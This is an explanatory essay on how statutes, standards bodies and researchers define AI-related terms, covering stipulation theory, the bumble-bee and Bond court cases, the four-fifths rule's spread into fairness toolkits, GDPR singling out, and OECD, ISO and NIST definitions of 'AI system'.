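# Legal and standards definitions of AI safety terms: whom they bind and whether researchers adopt them

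## Stipulated definitions and the problem of getting them adopted

Legislatures, regulators and standards bodies have defined AI safety terms such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic risk", "frontier model" and "AI red-teaming" (deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave, so that its developer can find the faults before others do). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains some of the best-known definitions, including one for "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". California and New York have since defined other terms in their laws on the most powerful models, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary vocabulary. Most of these terms were already in use before officials defined them. Engineers and researchers used them loosely, often in several senses at once, and many still do.

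Officials need a term to have a fixed meaning so that a company can tell whether legal duties apply to its model. Researchers need a shared meaning because two studies of "systemic risk" can confirm or contradict each other only if both are about the same thing. A statute does not automatically settle a term's meaning for the companies that must obey it, or lead everybody else to adopt that meaning by example. Philosophers disagree about whether anybody can get a population of speakers to take up a deliberately revised meaning, and two American court cases, one about bumble bees and one about a poisoned door knob, show how much can go wrong even where a legislature has the power to decide what a term means.

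### Reporting a meaning and stipulating one

A dictionary entry reports how people already use a word, so it can be false, as it would be if it defined "dog" as a cat. A stipulative definition sets what a word will mean in a given text or setting, so no survey of usage can refute it. Shields, in *On Stipulation*, gives the example of an author who announces that in this book "poverty" will mean an income too low to meet a person's basic needs. A reader who answers "that's false" has misunderstood what the author is doing. The reader may still object that the definition is bad for its purpose, for example because it is vague or departs needlessly from what other scholars mean.

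According to Shields, a stipulation entitles both speaker and audience to draw certain inferences and bars them from denying those inferences, but only if the audience accepts it. In this literature, "uptake" means that people use the term in its newly defined sense. Anyone can stipulate, whereas a general can command a private because of the general's office. Some philosophers have treated stipulation as a kind of decree, but several of their examples involve people in authority, such as a teacher who sets the questions for a course or a dictator who names her successor. Shields argues that in these cases the person's position gives the decree its force.

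A legal definition is close to a command for the companies its statute covers, but for a researcher outside the statute it is at most a proposal, and she can decide whether it is useful to her.

### Deutsch's dilemma

Philosophers call the deliberate improvement of concepts "conceptual engineering", and its implementation problem is the difficulty of getting people to adopt a revised concept. Deutsch (2020), in *Speaker's reference, stipulation, and a dilemma for conceptual engineers*, argues that this problem is worse than conceptual engineers suppose. Because concepts are obscure, he takes their target to be the meanings of words, which he divides into two kinds. A word's semantic meaning is what it means in the language, while its speaker's meaning is what somebody means by it on an occasion. The two differ whenever a speaker is ironic, mistaken or trying to mislead.

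Suppose someone announces that for the next minute she will use "dog" to mean cats. Her listeners will rightly take "dogs purr" as a remark about cats, but she is still speaking English, and the English word "dog" still refers to dogs. If she publishes the declaration and gains followers, who then gain followers of their own, the only change, according to Deutsch, is in what they mean when they say "dog".

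Deutsch accepts that words change meaning. "Meat" once meant food in general, and "Madagascar" once named a portion of the African mainland. But nobody knows how to bring about such a change on purpose, including how many speakers it takes, for how long, or whether their intentions could ever be enough. Some philosophers attribute the problem to externalism, the view that a word's meaning depends partly on matters outside speakers' minds, such as the history of its use. Deutsch is an externalist himself but thinks this diagnosis is too shallow. On any theory that makes meaning depend on more than speakers' intentions, revisers can stipulate a new meaning but still don't know how to make the word take it on.

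The alternative is to stipulate a meaning without trying to displace an existing one. A speaker may coin a word, as the philosopher Jennifer Nado did with "brollop", a desk chair with five legs, or give an old word an additional technical sense. Officials can count a person as an "adult" from the age of 18 for voter registration while everyone still calls some 17-year-olds borderline cases. This works, but Deutsch thinks it achieves very little beyond brevity. The economist who introduced "gross domestic product" did something valuable by identifying a property worth tracking, but naming it was trivial.

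Even if nearly all of that is right, stipulation may not be trivial in law. Deutsch objects that it solves no philosophical problem, but legislatures don't define terms for that purpose. The voting-age sense of "adult" settles no philosophical question, yet it determines who can vote. Deutsch allows in a footnote that some terms coined in social and political speech, such as "sexual harassment", may do more than save words. Most statutory definitions of AI terms are more like "adult", because officials have added a technical sense to an expression already in use (economists had long written about "systemic risk" in banking). That is all legislators need within the statute. Ignorance about how languages change becomes a problem only when someone hopes that the technical sense will replace the looser one outside it.

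### Changing a dialect instead of a language

Matsui (2024), in *Local Conceptual Engineering in a Linguistic Subgroup and the Implementation Problem*, thinks that the participants in this debate have used the wrong standard of success. Steffen Koch had replied to Deutsch that speakers have collective, long-term control over meanings, since a word's meaning will change if enough people use it in a new way for long enough. Matsui objects that this shows that deliberate change is possible but not that it is feasible, and that a reviser may not need enormous numbers of people anyway. Mark Pinder had proposed a much lower standard, on which a reviser succeeds once she has made clear what she will mean by a word and her hearer interprets her accordingly. She can meet that standard even if nobody ever uses the word that way again.

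In between, Matsui puts a process with five stages:

1. Everyone in the community uses the term in its established sense.
2. Somebody starts to use it, or proposes to use it, in a new sense.
3. Others copy the new use.
4. The new sense becomes the convention within a subgroup, which now has in effect its own dialect.
5. The dialect spreads until the new sense is conventional in the community at large.

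An attempt that stops at stage 4 may be a complete success if its proponents wanted nothing more. Botanists count tomatoes, cucumbers and pumpkins as fruit. Most other English speakers do not, and it is not clear that botanists ever tried to change their minds. A local convention can also be worth having when its proponents hoped for more. Suppose disabled people and their allies come to use "disability" for the product of an impairment and its social surroundings, rather than the impairment alone. They can then describe their experience to one another better, even if the wider public never adopts the usage. A later campaign could also start from stage 4, which should be easier than starting from nothing.

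This does not answer the part of the dilemma about whole languages, and Matsui says explicitly that he has shown nothing about the prospects in society at large. He also stays neutral on whether a meaning in a dialect is semantic meaning at all, so Deutsch could reply that botanists merely share a habit of speaker's meaning. (Deutsch's own view of this example is odder. He holds that tomatoes have always been fruit, in the only sense the word has, and that the many people who deny it are wrong.) This question matters little to a legislature or a standards body, whose members want a group of people who reliably mean the same thing by a term when they deal with each other. Nobody could discover, either, that a threshold in a statute had been the true meaning of the word all along.

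Matsui adds that speakers of a dialect can use the special sense of a term among themselves and the ordinary sense with outsiders, much as a bilingual person switches languages. This matters for companies because a developer's lawyers might use "systemic risk" as the AI Act defines it in a filing to Brussels, while its researchers use the term in another sense in a blog post, without either group making a mistake.

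### Institutions that enforce uptake

People can come to share a convention through enforcement as well as imitation. Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, argue that a society could completely overcome the implementation problem by building institutions that prescribe concepts and enforce their use. Other philosophers had compared a new concept to a new gene, which its inventor releases into a population and can only hope will spread. Queloz and Bieber think this comparison hides a choice, because how much control anyone has over other people's concepts depends on which institutions a society decides to have.

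Medicine and law already have ways to get stipulated definitions adopted. In medicine, the World Health Organization maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and periodically revises it so that clinicians, regulators, drug companies, lawyers and health insurers can change their categories together. Training and the requirements for admission and advancement keep members of the profession using its terms. In law, a central authority in each jurisdiction controls the operative concepts, a hierarchy of offices recognises that authority, and law schools teach both the current terms and the rules for revising them. Queloz and Bieber describe these arrangements but do not measure how well they work. They probably overstate a little how smoothly lawyers respond to a central source.

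Queloz and Bieber do not want the method to spread far. Their liberal objection draws on Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", a political theory that calls for limits on power because of what powerful people have done to weaker ones. A body able to improve a society's concepts could also corrupt them. The diarist Victor Klemperer recorded how the Nazi regime narrowed "heroism" to military bravery, which it did without a stipulative definition, through twelve years of newspapers, broadcasts and schoolbooks. Queloz and Bieber also think that imposing a concept is not always milder than imposing a belief, because people's freedom to judge for themselves what falls under the concept can be empty. A government could tailor a concept of legitimacy so closely to itself that anyone who used the concept would have to conclude that the government was legitimate.

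They take seriously the worry that oppressive concepts are already everywhere and that making reform hard only protects them. They reply that the people who already have power, whom those concepts often serve, would probably capture the new instrument too.

The democratic objection goes further, because it applies even to a well-behaved state. If a country had free elections and its parliament voted on every concept that a Ministry of Conceptual Engineering enforced, the votes would not help for long. The ministry would control the terms in which citizens understand their own interests and judge their rulers, so the state's power would shape the consent that ought to limit it.

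Other reasons can outweigh both objections, and the objections weaken as the control gets narrower. Queloz and Bieber accept control in professions that depend on people using terms the same way, provided the controlling body has power over only one domain, says openly when it is revising a concept, and is accountable, for instance to members who can vote its officers out.

Definitions in an AI statute meet these checks fairly well. Legislators typically limit a definition to the purposes of the act, publish it, and face elections. Members of a standards committee are just as open, but voters cannot remove them. Restriction to a domain is harder to apply, and Queloz and Bieber admit that it is difficult to draw the line. When AI researchers use a legal definition in their own work, they take it outside the domain for which legislators wrote it. That need not be a problem if someone persuaded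 them that the definition was useful, since Queloz and Bieber want to preserve persuasion. It would be more worrying if a funding agency refused grants to people who used the word in another sense.

### Bees as fish, and the limits of a definition

In *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022), the California Court of Appeal had to decide whether a bumble bee is a fish. The California Endangered Species Act of 1984 protects any native "bird, mammal, fish, amphibian, reptile, or plant" that the state's Fish and Game Commission lists as endangered or threatened. The act does not name insects there, but it is part of the Fish and Game Code, and section 2 applies the code's definitions throughout unless the context requires otherwise. Section 45 defines a fish as "a wild fish, mollusk, crustacean, invertebrate, amphibian", or a part, spawn or ovum of one, and a bee is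 an invertebrate. The court held that the commission had acted lawfully when it made four species of bumble bee candidates for listing.

The judges conceded that people commonly understand "fish" to mean aquatic animals, and that the scope of section 45 is ambiguous. But they reasoned that courts follow a legislature's technical definition of a word over its ordinary meaning, and that courts should read conservation laws generously. To resolve the remaining ambiguity, they turned to history. The most telling evidence was the listing of the Trinity bristle snail, which lives on land. The commission had listed it as a rare animal in 1980, and in 1984 the legislature carried all earlier listings over into the new act. Because a snail is not a bird, mammal, amphibian, reptile or plant, it could have qualified only as a fish.

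The growers' groups objected, among other things, that the act names amphibians separately, which would be pointless if "fish" already included them. The court acknowledged this tension but treated the rule against redundant words as a guide that gives way to evidence of what the legislature intended.

The practical effects were immediate because California forbids people to "take" a candidate species as if it were already listed, as the law firm Briscoe Ivester & Bazel explained in *Bumblebees Are "Fish," California Court Rules. Next, Pigs Fly?* Stanford Law School, whose clinic had represented the environmental groups, celebrated the win in *Native Bumblebees Become First Insects Protected Under the California Endangered Species Act* (2022). According to the American Bar Association (2022), journalists and the public seized on the amusing storyline that bees are fish, though presumably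 none of them began to use the word "fish" that way. As one would expect from Deutsch's argument, the definition changed what farmers may do without changing ordinary English.

Officials disagreed for decades about whether the definition of fish in section 45 covered insects. When the legislature added invertebrates to it in 1969, the agencies that supported the change gave examples such as starfish, sea urchins, sponges and worms. In 1980 a deputy attorney general advised that the commission could list insects, and it voted to list three butterflies. The Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state regulations, refused to approve the listing on the ground that insects are not fish, and the commission dropped them. Legislators later struck "invertebrates" from the draft of the 1984 act. The wildlife department considered the word unnecessary, given section 45, while the growers later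 read the deletion as a decision to leave invertebrates unprotected. In 1998 the Attorney General concluded that insects were ineligible for listing. The trial judge in the bee case thought that "invertebrates" in section 45 clearly meant marine ones. In 2022 an appeal court held that the definition, which had not changed in substance since 1969, did cover insects.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed a broad definition to bring it closer to everyday speech. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, discovered that her husband was the father of her closest friend's child. She went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread two toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob, hoping to cause a rash. The friend burned her thumb once and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon under the 1998 statute that implements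 the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The statute's literal wording covers her. It defines a "chemical weapon" as a toxic chemical intended for any purpose the statute doesn't permit. Permitted purposes include peaceful industrial and medical ones. A "toxic chemical" is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals. The lower appeal court upheld the conviction but conceded that, on the government's reading, every "kitchen cupboard and cleaning cabinet in America" might hold chemical weapons.

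Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, held that the statute did not reach Bond. He relied mainly on the division of powers between the federal government and the states. Courts do not read a federal law as taking over the punishment of local crime unless Congress has clearly said so. In looking for that clear sign, he considered ordinary meaning and wrote that "an educated user of English" would not describe what Bond did as involving a chemical weapon, a passage the Wisconsin State Public Defender quoted in *SCOTUS reads chemical weapons statute narrowly, avoiding constitutional issue* (2014). According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official summary, judges may look to the ordinary meaning of a defined term when the breadth of its definition creates ambiguity.

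Justice Scalia agreed that Bond should win but rejected the majority's reasoning. If ordinary meaning could prevail over the unambiguous words of a definition, he wrote, "there would hardly be any use in providing a definition" (quoted in a Marquette University Law School commentary). He has a point, but the two rulings weaken definitions less than they seem to. The majority in Bond relied on a presumption about federal power that will not arise in most disputes over a defined term, and did not hold that ordinary meaning always wins. The California judges also found an ambiguity, which they resolved using legislative history and a duty to read the statute generously.

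Judges in both cases were deciding what rights and duties people had. Plunkett (2023), in *Legal Interpretation, Conceptual Ethics, and Alternative Legal Concepts*, sets out the legal philosopher Mark Greenberg's distinction between the linguistic meaning of a legal text and what a provision contributes to the content of the law. This distinction helps explain how a definition can be fully explicit and still leave its legal effect open. It also suggests that the choice of label matters. A familiar word such as "weapon" gives a future judge an everyday meaning to fall back on, while a clumsy phrase such as "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" offers less of one.

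### Whom the definitions bind

Bodies with very different powers define AI terms, and the EU uses more types of instrument than most. Its legislators can authorise the European Commission to amend or supplement parts of a law through a delegated act. The Commission also publishes guidelines on how it interprets the law. A code of practice sets out steps that companies can commit to taking to meet their duties. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching legal duty.

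| Source of the definition | Whom it binds | Who interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (an EU regulation, a US state law) | Everyone within its scope | Courts; for EU law, in the end the Court of Justice of the EU |
| Delegated act | The same parties as the statute it amends or supplements | The same courts, which can also annul it |
| Official guidelines | No company directly; in practice they commit the authority that issued them | That authority first, though a court may disagree |
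| Code of practice | Companies that sign it, as a voluntary commitment | For the EU's code, the Commission's AI Office, subject to the courts on the underlying duties |
| Harmonised standard | Nobody; following it brings a presumption of compliance | The standards bodies in everyday use, the Court of Justice in a dispute |
| Voluntary standard (ISO, NIST) | Nobody, unless a contract or a law adopts it | The body that wrote it, or a court where a contract or law adopts it |

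The formal column understates the influence of the softer instruments. A company that ignores a code or a harmonised standard must still meet the underlying duty and show by other means that it has done so. Guidelines don't bind companies, but few compliance officers will go against the published interpretation of an authority that can fine their employer. A detailed working definition in one of these documents may therefore affect conduct more than the short statutory definition.

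### How to tell whether a definition has taken hold

A legal definition solves the implementation problem for the parties it binds if they meet three conditions. First, they use the term as defined wherever the law requires it, such as in a notification to a regulator. Second, they agree with one another and with the regulator on what the term covers. California's officials disagreed about butterflies despite reading the same text. Third, they keep the defined sense in documents the law does not govern, such as research papers and blog posts, where they would be free to switch back to their usual sense, like Matsui's dialect speakers. The law directly enforces only the first condition, which a company's compliance department could meet without changing how anyone else there uses the term.

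Spillover is the use of a legally fixed meaning, for non-legal purposes, by people whom the law does not bind. It has three grades. In the weakest, researchers only cite the legal meaning, for example by opening a paper with a line from a statute to show that the topic matters, then using a looser notion. In the next, they turn the meaning into something measurable, so that the paper's results depend on it. In the strongest, they adopt it as their ordinary vocabulary and use the word in the legal sense without thinking to mention the law, which is what a new convention in Matsui's sense would look like. Citations are the easiest to count but the weakest evidence that usage has changed. Measurement is better evidence but not conclusive, since a researcher may build a test for a legal category because a client has to comply with the law, and mean something else by the same word in her next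 paper.

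## 1978 to 2022: how a US employment rule became a machine-learning metric

Ten years before the EU adopted its AI Act, machine-learning researchers took the four-fifths figure from US employment law and used it to measure whether an algorithm is fair. The figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, in which four federal agencies explained in 1978 how they would judge employers' hiring tests. This is probably the clearest earlier case of machine-learning researchers adopting a legal term, though they left out most of the procedure around the number.

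### A rule of thumb for enforcement agencies

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can violate Title VII without intending to discriminate, by imposing a requirement that shuts out more Black than white workers and has little to do with the job. Lawyers call this "disparate impact". The Guidelines use "adverse impact" for much the same thing.

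Under the four-fifths rule, an agency will generally see evidence of adverse impact if an employer's selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. For example, if an employer hires 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold. If the employer had hired 50% of the women, the ratio would have been 0.83, and the agency would generally not have treated the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

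The word "generally" allows for exceptions in both directions, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), lists in the same paragraph of the regulation. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. An employer whose test has an adverse impact can also defend the test by validating it, which means showing that it measures or predicts job performance.

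In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) traced the 80% figure to Californian guidance of 1972. The figure was not derived from a theory of discrimination. They found no official explanation for it, only a recollection that the drafters compromised between a group that wanted 70% and a group that wanted 90%. The staff who had to apply the guidance could not run significance tests, but anyone could calculate a ratio. The EEOC later needed a similarly simple test to sort through an estimated 80,000 investigations a year. In a set of questions and answers on the Guidelines, the agencies wrote that the rule "is not intended as a legal definition".

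Courts have not made the four-fifths rule the definition of disparate impact. People who sue over disparate impact must first show, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiffs can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs. Raghavan and Kim (2024) write in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that a selection-rate ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

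The four-fifths rule can be unreliable when there are few applicants. For example, two firms might each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex, and the other had 10. The smaller firm hired three men and two women. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated an adverse impact on men. Courts therefore rely more on significance tests, which estimate how likely a gap of that size is to arise by chance.

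### The rule as an equation

The mathematical version comes from Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, which they presented at a data-mining conference the following year. They wanted to check an algorithm for unintentional bias even when its owner will not disclose how it works. On their definition, a data set has disparate impact if

Pr(C = YES | X = 0) / Pr(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

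Here C is the decision, such as whether to hire someone, and X is the person's group, with X = 1 for the majority and X = 0 for the minority. The left-hand side is the share of the minority that gets the good outcome divided by the share of the majority that does.

Because this definition is exact, Feldman and colleagues could prove a theorem about it. The theorem concerns an auditor who tries to guess each person's group from the other data about them. The auditor's balanced error rate is the average of the share of majority members mistaken for minority members and the share of minority members mistaken for majority members. Random guessing gives a rate of 1/2. They showed that a decision with disparate impact is possible on a data set exactly when someone can guess the group with a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of the minority that the decision selects.

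The hiring example shows why, taking men as the majority. Suppose the auditor guesses that everyone the employer hired is a man and everyone it rejected is a woman. The guess is wrong for 40% of the men and 45% of the women, an average error of 42.5%. That is below the threshold of 1/2 − 0.45/8, or about 44.4%, as it must be whenever the ratio is below 0.8. Conversely, if no method of guessing gets the error down to the threshold, no algorithm that uses only those data can have disparate impact in this sense, so the auditor can certify the data without seeing the algorithm. Feldman and colleagues also devised a way to alter a data set so that people's groups can no longer be predicted from it, while keeping much of the other information.

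None of this would have been possible with the full legal concept, because it includes the question of whether an employer had a good enough reason for a requirement such as a diploma, and a mathematical proof can't settle that.

### Fairness toolkits

Programmers built the ratio into fairness toolkits, software packages that developers use to check their own models. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in the first version of *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, surveyed the main ones. These were the figures for four open-source toolkits in February 2022:

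| Toolkit | Downloads | Its name for the ratio | Suggests an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | 391,898 | Selection rate ratio | No |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | 178,736 | Disparate impact ratio | Yes |
| Aequitas | 83,750 | Impact parity | Yes |
| Audit-AI (pymetrics) | 21,159 | 4/5 test | Yes |

Watkins and colleagues report at least 600,000 downloads in total and find this alarming. The total makes their case look stronger than it is, because more than half of the downloads were of Fairlearn, whose developers they praise for avoiding both the legal name and the threshold. The other three had about 284,000 downloads, and a download count is weak evidence of how many people relied on the threshold for a real decision.

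Their examples are more persuasive than the total. The developers of Audit-AI described a ratio above 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", which it has never been. The Aequitas team applied a band from 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures too, such as the false positive rate, for which the Guidelines offer no support. Fairplay AI sold a tool for monitoring mortgages with an 80% cut-off, although the federal fair-lending regulations do not mention the four-fifths rule. Leaving the number out of a toolkit did not always prevent its use. One data scientist who could not find a threshold in Fairlearn looked one up in IBM's toolkit and used 80%.

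This goes well beyond citing a law to show that a topic matters, because the software's output depends on the borrowed number. The number also appears in textbook-style explanations. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) states that if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest, "then there is a disparate impact". The guide explains that disparate impact is not in itself illegal, but it omits the rule's qualifiers "generally" and "evidence of".

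### What changed on the way

Watkins and colleagues reconstruct the path from the regulation to the equation as a series of small rewordings. A ratio that agencies will generally regard as evidence becomes one that *defines* disparate impact. Employment decisions become any decision with a good and a bad outcome. Race, sex and ethnic group become any attribute with two values. Finally, the rows of whatever data set the researcher has to hand become the population for comparison, which in court is often a matter of dispute. (Should a Brooklyn fire station's recruits resemble Brooklyn, or all of New York?)

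Feldman and colleagues also changed the denominator from the highest group's selection rate, which the agencies use, to the majority group's. Suppose an employer selects 50% of the majority group, 70% of a second group and 45% of a third. An agency would divide by 70%, giving 0.64 for the third group and 0.71 for the majority, both below the 0.8 threshold. Under Feldman and colleagues' definition, the third group's ratio is 45/50, or 0.9, which passes. Watkins and colleagues show that restoring the highest rate as the denominator easily fixes this, but they don't think any fix would justify the name "disparate impact", and they urge researchers to stop using it for the metric.

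The 2014 paper by Feldman and colleagues already contains much of a reply. They wrote that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", that business necessity can excuse disparate impact, and that their definition ignores statistical significance. They fairly described the definition as a generalisation of the agencies' rule. But a few pages later they referred to "the legal definition we base our work on", and they gave their imaginary auditor the job of verifying that an algorithm is not liable for a claim of disparate impact. A reader who remembered those sentences but forgot the caveats would have understood the rule roughly as the toolkits present it.

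The critics go too far when they call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding. Raghavan and Kim note that a ratio below four-fifths has sometimes been enough to start a case, and that some courts use it to judge whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice. Their main worry is that developers make the ratio a target during training, whereas courts look back at what an employer's practice did. A model can meet that target without getting any better at recognising good candidates from the disadvantaged group.

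*Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) objects more generally that computer scientists model an idealised doctrine, while American judges have been narrowing the real one for decades. Some later research addresses the parts of the doctrine that the ratio leaves out. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) examines whether an algorithm could be made fairer without reducing its accuracy, which bears directly on the business necessity defence.

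### Singling out, a more careful translation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, so companies need to know when data count as anonymous. The regulation mentions "singling out" once, in an explanatory recital, as an example of a means of identifying someone, but does not define it. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory group of European regulators, described singling out as the possibility of isolating records that identify an individual in a data set.

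*Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) points out that isolation by itself is too easy. If an attacker picks a date at random without seeing any of a data set of 365 people, there is about a 37% chance that exactly one person in it has that birthday. A follow-up, *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024), implies that a law requiring isolation to be impossible would rule out every way of releasing data, including releasing nothing.

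Cohen and Nissim therefore defined a narrower event called "predicate singling out". It occurs when an attacker uses the published output to write a description that fits exactly one person in the data, and that a random member of the population would have a negligible chance of fitting. A birthday doesn't qualify because too many people share it. A method of releasing data is secure if no attacker can succeed with more than negligible probability.

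They proved that differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one person's data has much effect on the output, is secure in this sense. They also showed that k-anonymity, an older technique that blurs records until each matches at least k − 1 others, is not secure under mild assumptions. The Working Party had concluded that k-anonymity removed the risk of singling out. They further proved that two methods that are each secure can be insecure when used together.

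Cohen and Nissim gave their mathematical notion its own name, predicate singling out, and deliberately made it weaker than the legal one. They argue that a method that fails their test does not meet the GDPR's standard for anonymity, but that passing the test does not show compliance. A lawyer could still dispute the first claim, because the recital covers only means "reasonably likely to be used", and the attacker in a mathematical definition may be more capable than any likely one. But the lawyer would have an explicit argument to dispute, whereas users of a toolkit with a "disparate impact" function never see one.

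Cohen and Nissim also had less temptation to borrow a number from the law, since the GDPR contains none for singling out. Researchers can adopt a number more easily than the exceptions and procedures around it. A programmer can compute a selection ratio from two columns of data, but judging business necessity requires knowing what the job involves and what other tests the employer could have used. Researchers may also adopt the thresholds in AI statutes for the amount of computation used to train a model without the exceptions that come with them.

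### The rule's legal standing in 2025 and 2026

The four-fifths rule never bound the courts, and federal agencies are now abandoning it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to stop enforcing the law on disparate impact. The EEOC then told its staff to close most pending investigations based only on disparate impact, as Mondaq reported in *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. In June 2026 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the Guidelines rely on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII to the extent that they allow liability for effects alone. The Labor Department rescinded its own copy of the Guidelines, effective 26 October.

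The EEOC's copy is the one that matters most to private employers. On 16 October 2026 the commission sent the White House a final rule to rescind the interpretive parts, which probably include the four-fifths paragraph, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The EEOC had planned to publish it in November, with effect from January 2027, but no publication had been reported by 4 December. The four-fifths rule remains in the regulations until the rescission takes effect, although the agency has largely given up the investigations it was meant to help sort.

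Title VII has not changed. Private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact, as the law firm Duane Morris pointed out in *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026), and judges can still use significance tests. Rescinding the Guidelines would also remove employers' assurance that validating a test in the way they describe will satisfy the EEOC. It would not require anyone to update a fairness toolkit, so a developer could still get a pass or a fail at 0.8 after the EEOC had withdrawn the paragraph that the number came from.

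## 2009 to 2026: how the OECD, ISO and NIST built a shared vocabulary

Programmers borrowed the four-fifths rule from regulators, but the term "AI system" mostly moved in the other direction. Legislators in Brussels, Washington and Denver took their definitions from organisations that cannot bind anybody, and those organisations had taken much of theirs from a university textbook.

The earliest of these texts is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of non-binding principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a joint AI vocabulary in 2022, and NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.

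Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, traced most of the official definitions to the OECD, and through it to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, whose third edition appeared in 2009. They searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym, and kept 37 of the 896 papers they screened. They also manually reviewed more than 80 official, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, with some definitions counted twice.

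Sun and colleagues could often read only previews of ISO's paywalled standards, and their academic search covered only English. They also had trouble telling original definitions from uncredited copies. These limitations probably do not change the main account of who borrowed definitions from whom, because the OECD's experts and NIST both named their sources.

### From a textbook agent to an "AI system"

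Russell and Norvig describe AI in terms of agents. An agent perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators, such as a robot's motors. Its "agent function" is an abstract rule that assigns an action to every possible history of perceptions. Its "agent program" is the software that carries out the rule on a physical machine.

In 2019 the OECD's expert group turned Russell and Norvig's agent into an "AI system" made up of sensors, actuators and an "operational logic" that converts input into output. The group left out the computing device, which Russell and Norvig had included. Sun and colleagues point out that, under this definition, a self-driving car has a radar, an engine and a logical mapping between the two, but no computer. The experts also allowed people to serve as sensors and actuators, so a bank employee who refuses a loan because of a software-generated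 credit score is part of the AI system.

The joint ISO/IEC vocabulary, *Information technology* (2022), is usually called by its number, 22989. It differs subtly from the OECD text. Where the OECD referred to varying levels of autonomy, ISO/IEC referred to varying levels of automation and reserved "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that works all day unattended has some autonomy in the OECD's sense but none in ISO/IEC's. ISO/IEC also defined "artificial general intelligence" weakly, requiring only that a system perform a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, which a present-day chatbot arguably does. The committee added a note that people often use the term for systems that can do everything a human can.

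In 2023, NIST combined the OECD and ISO definitions by defining an AI system as an "engineered or machine-based system", and credited both organizations. The OECD then revised its own definition in November of that year.

| Definition of "AI system" | Objectives | Outputs | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Set by humans | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Varying levels of autonomy |
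| ISO/IEC, 2022 | Set by humans | Content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions | Varying levels of automation |
| NIST, 2023 | A given set | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Varying levels of autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Varying autonomy and adaptiveness |

The OECD explained that it dropped "human-defined" from the definition because developers do not explicitly program the objectives of a system such as ChatGPT, which acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback during training. It added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, although it regards content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. It changed "real" environments to "physical" ones because it considers virtual environments real too.

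The first change matters most for safety. A system that picked up a goal nobody had given it would clearly still be an AI system under the OECD's new wording, but a lawyer could argue that it fell outside ISO/IEC's definition.

The OECD also revised its definition to align it with regulation under way in the EU and Japan. The European Commission had based its 2021 proposal for the AI Act on the OECD's 2019 text, and the final Act of 2024 closely follows the revised one. Sun and colleagues call this a two-way feedback loop. The OECD and the EU therefore did not reach their similar definitions independently, but their agreement does show that officials can coordinate on a definition without anyone having the power to impose it.

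### How "AI model" lost its boundary

Russell and Norvig use "model" to mean an agent's knowledge of how the world works, which only some agents have. A household robot that cannot see into a closed fridge could use a model to predict that the food inside is going off, but it would need more than the model to decide whether to throw the food away.

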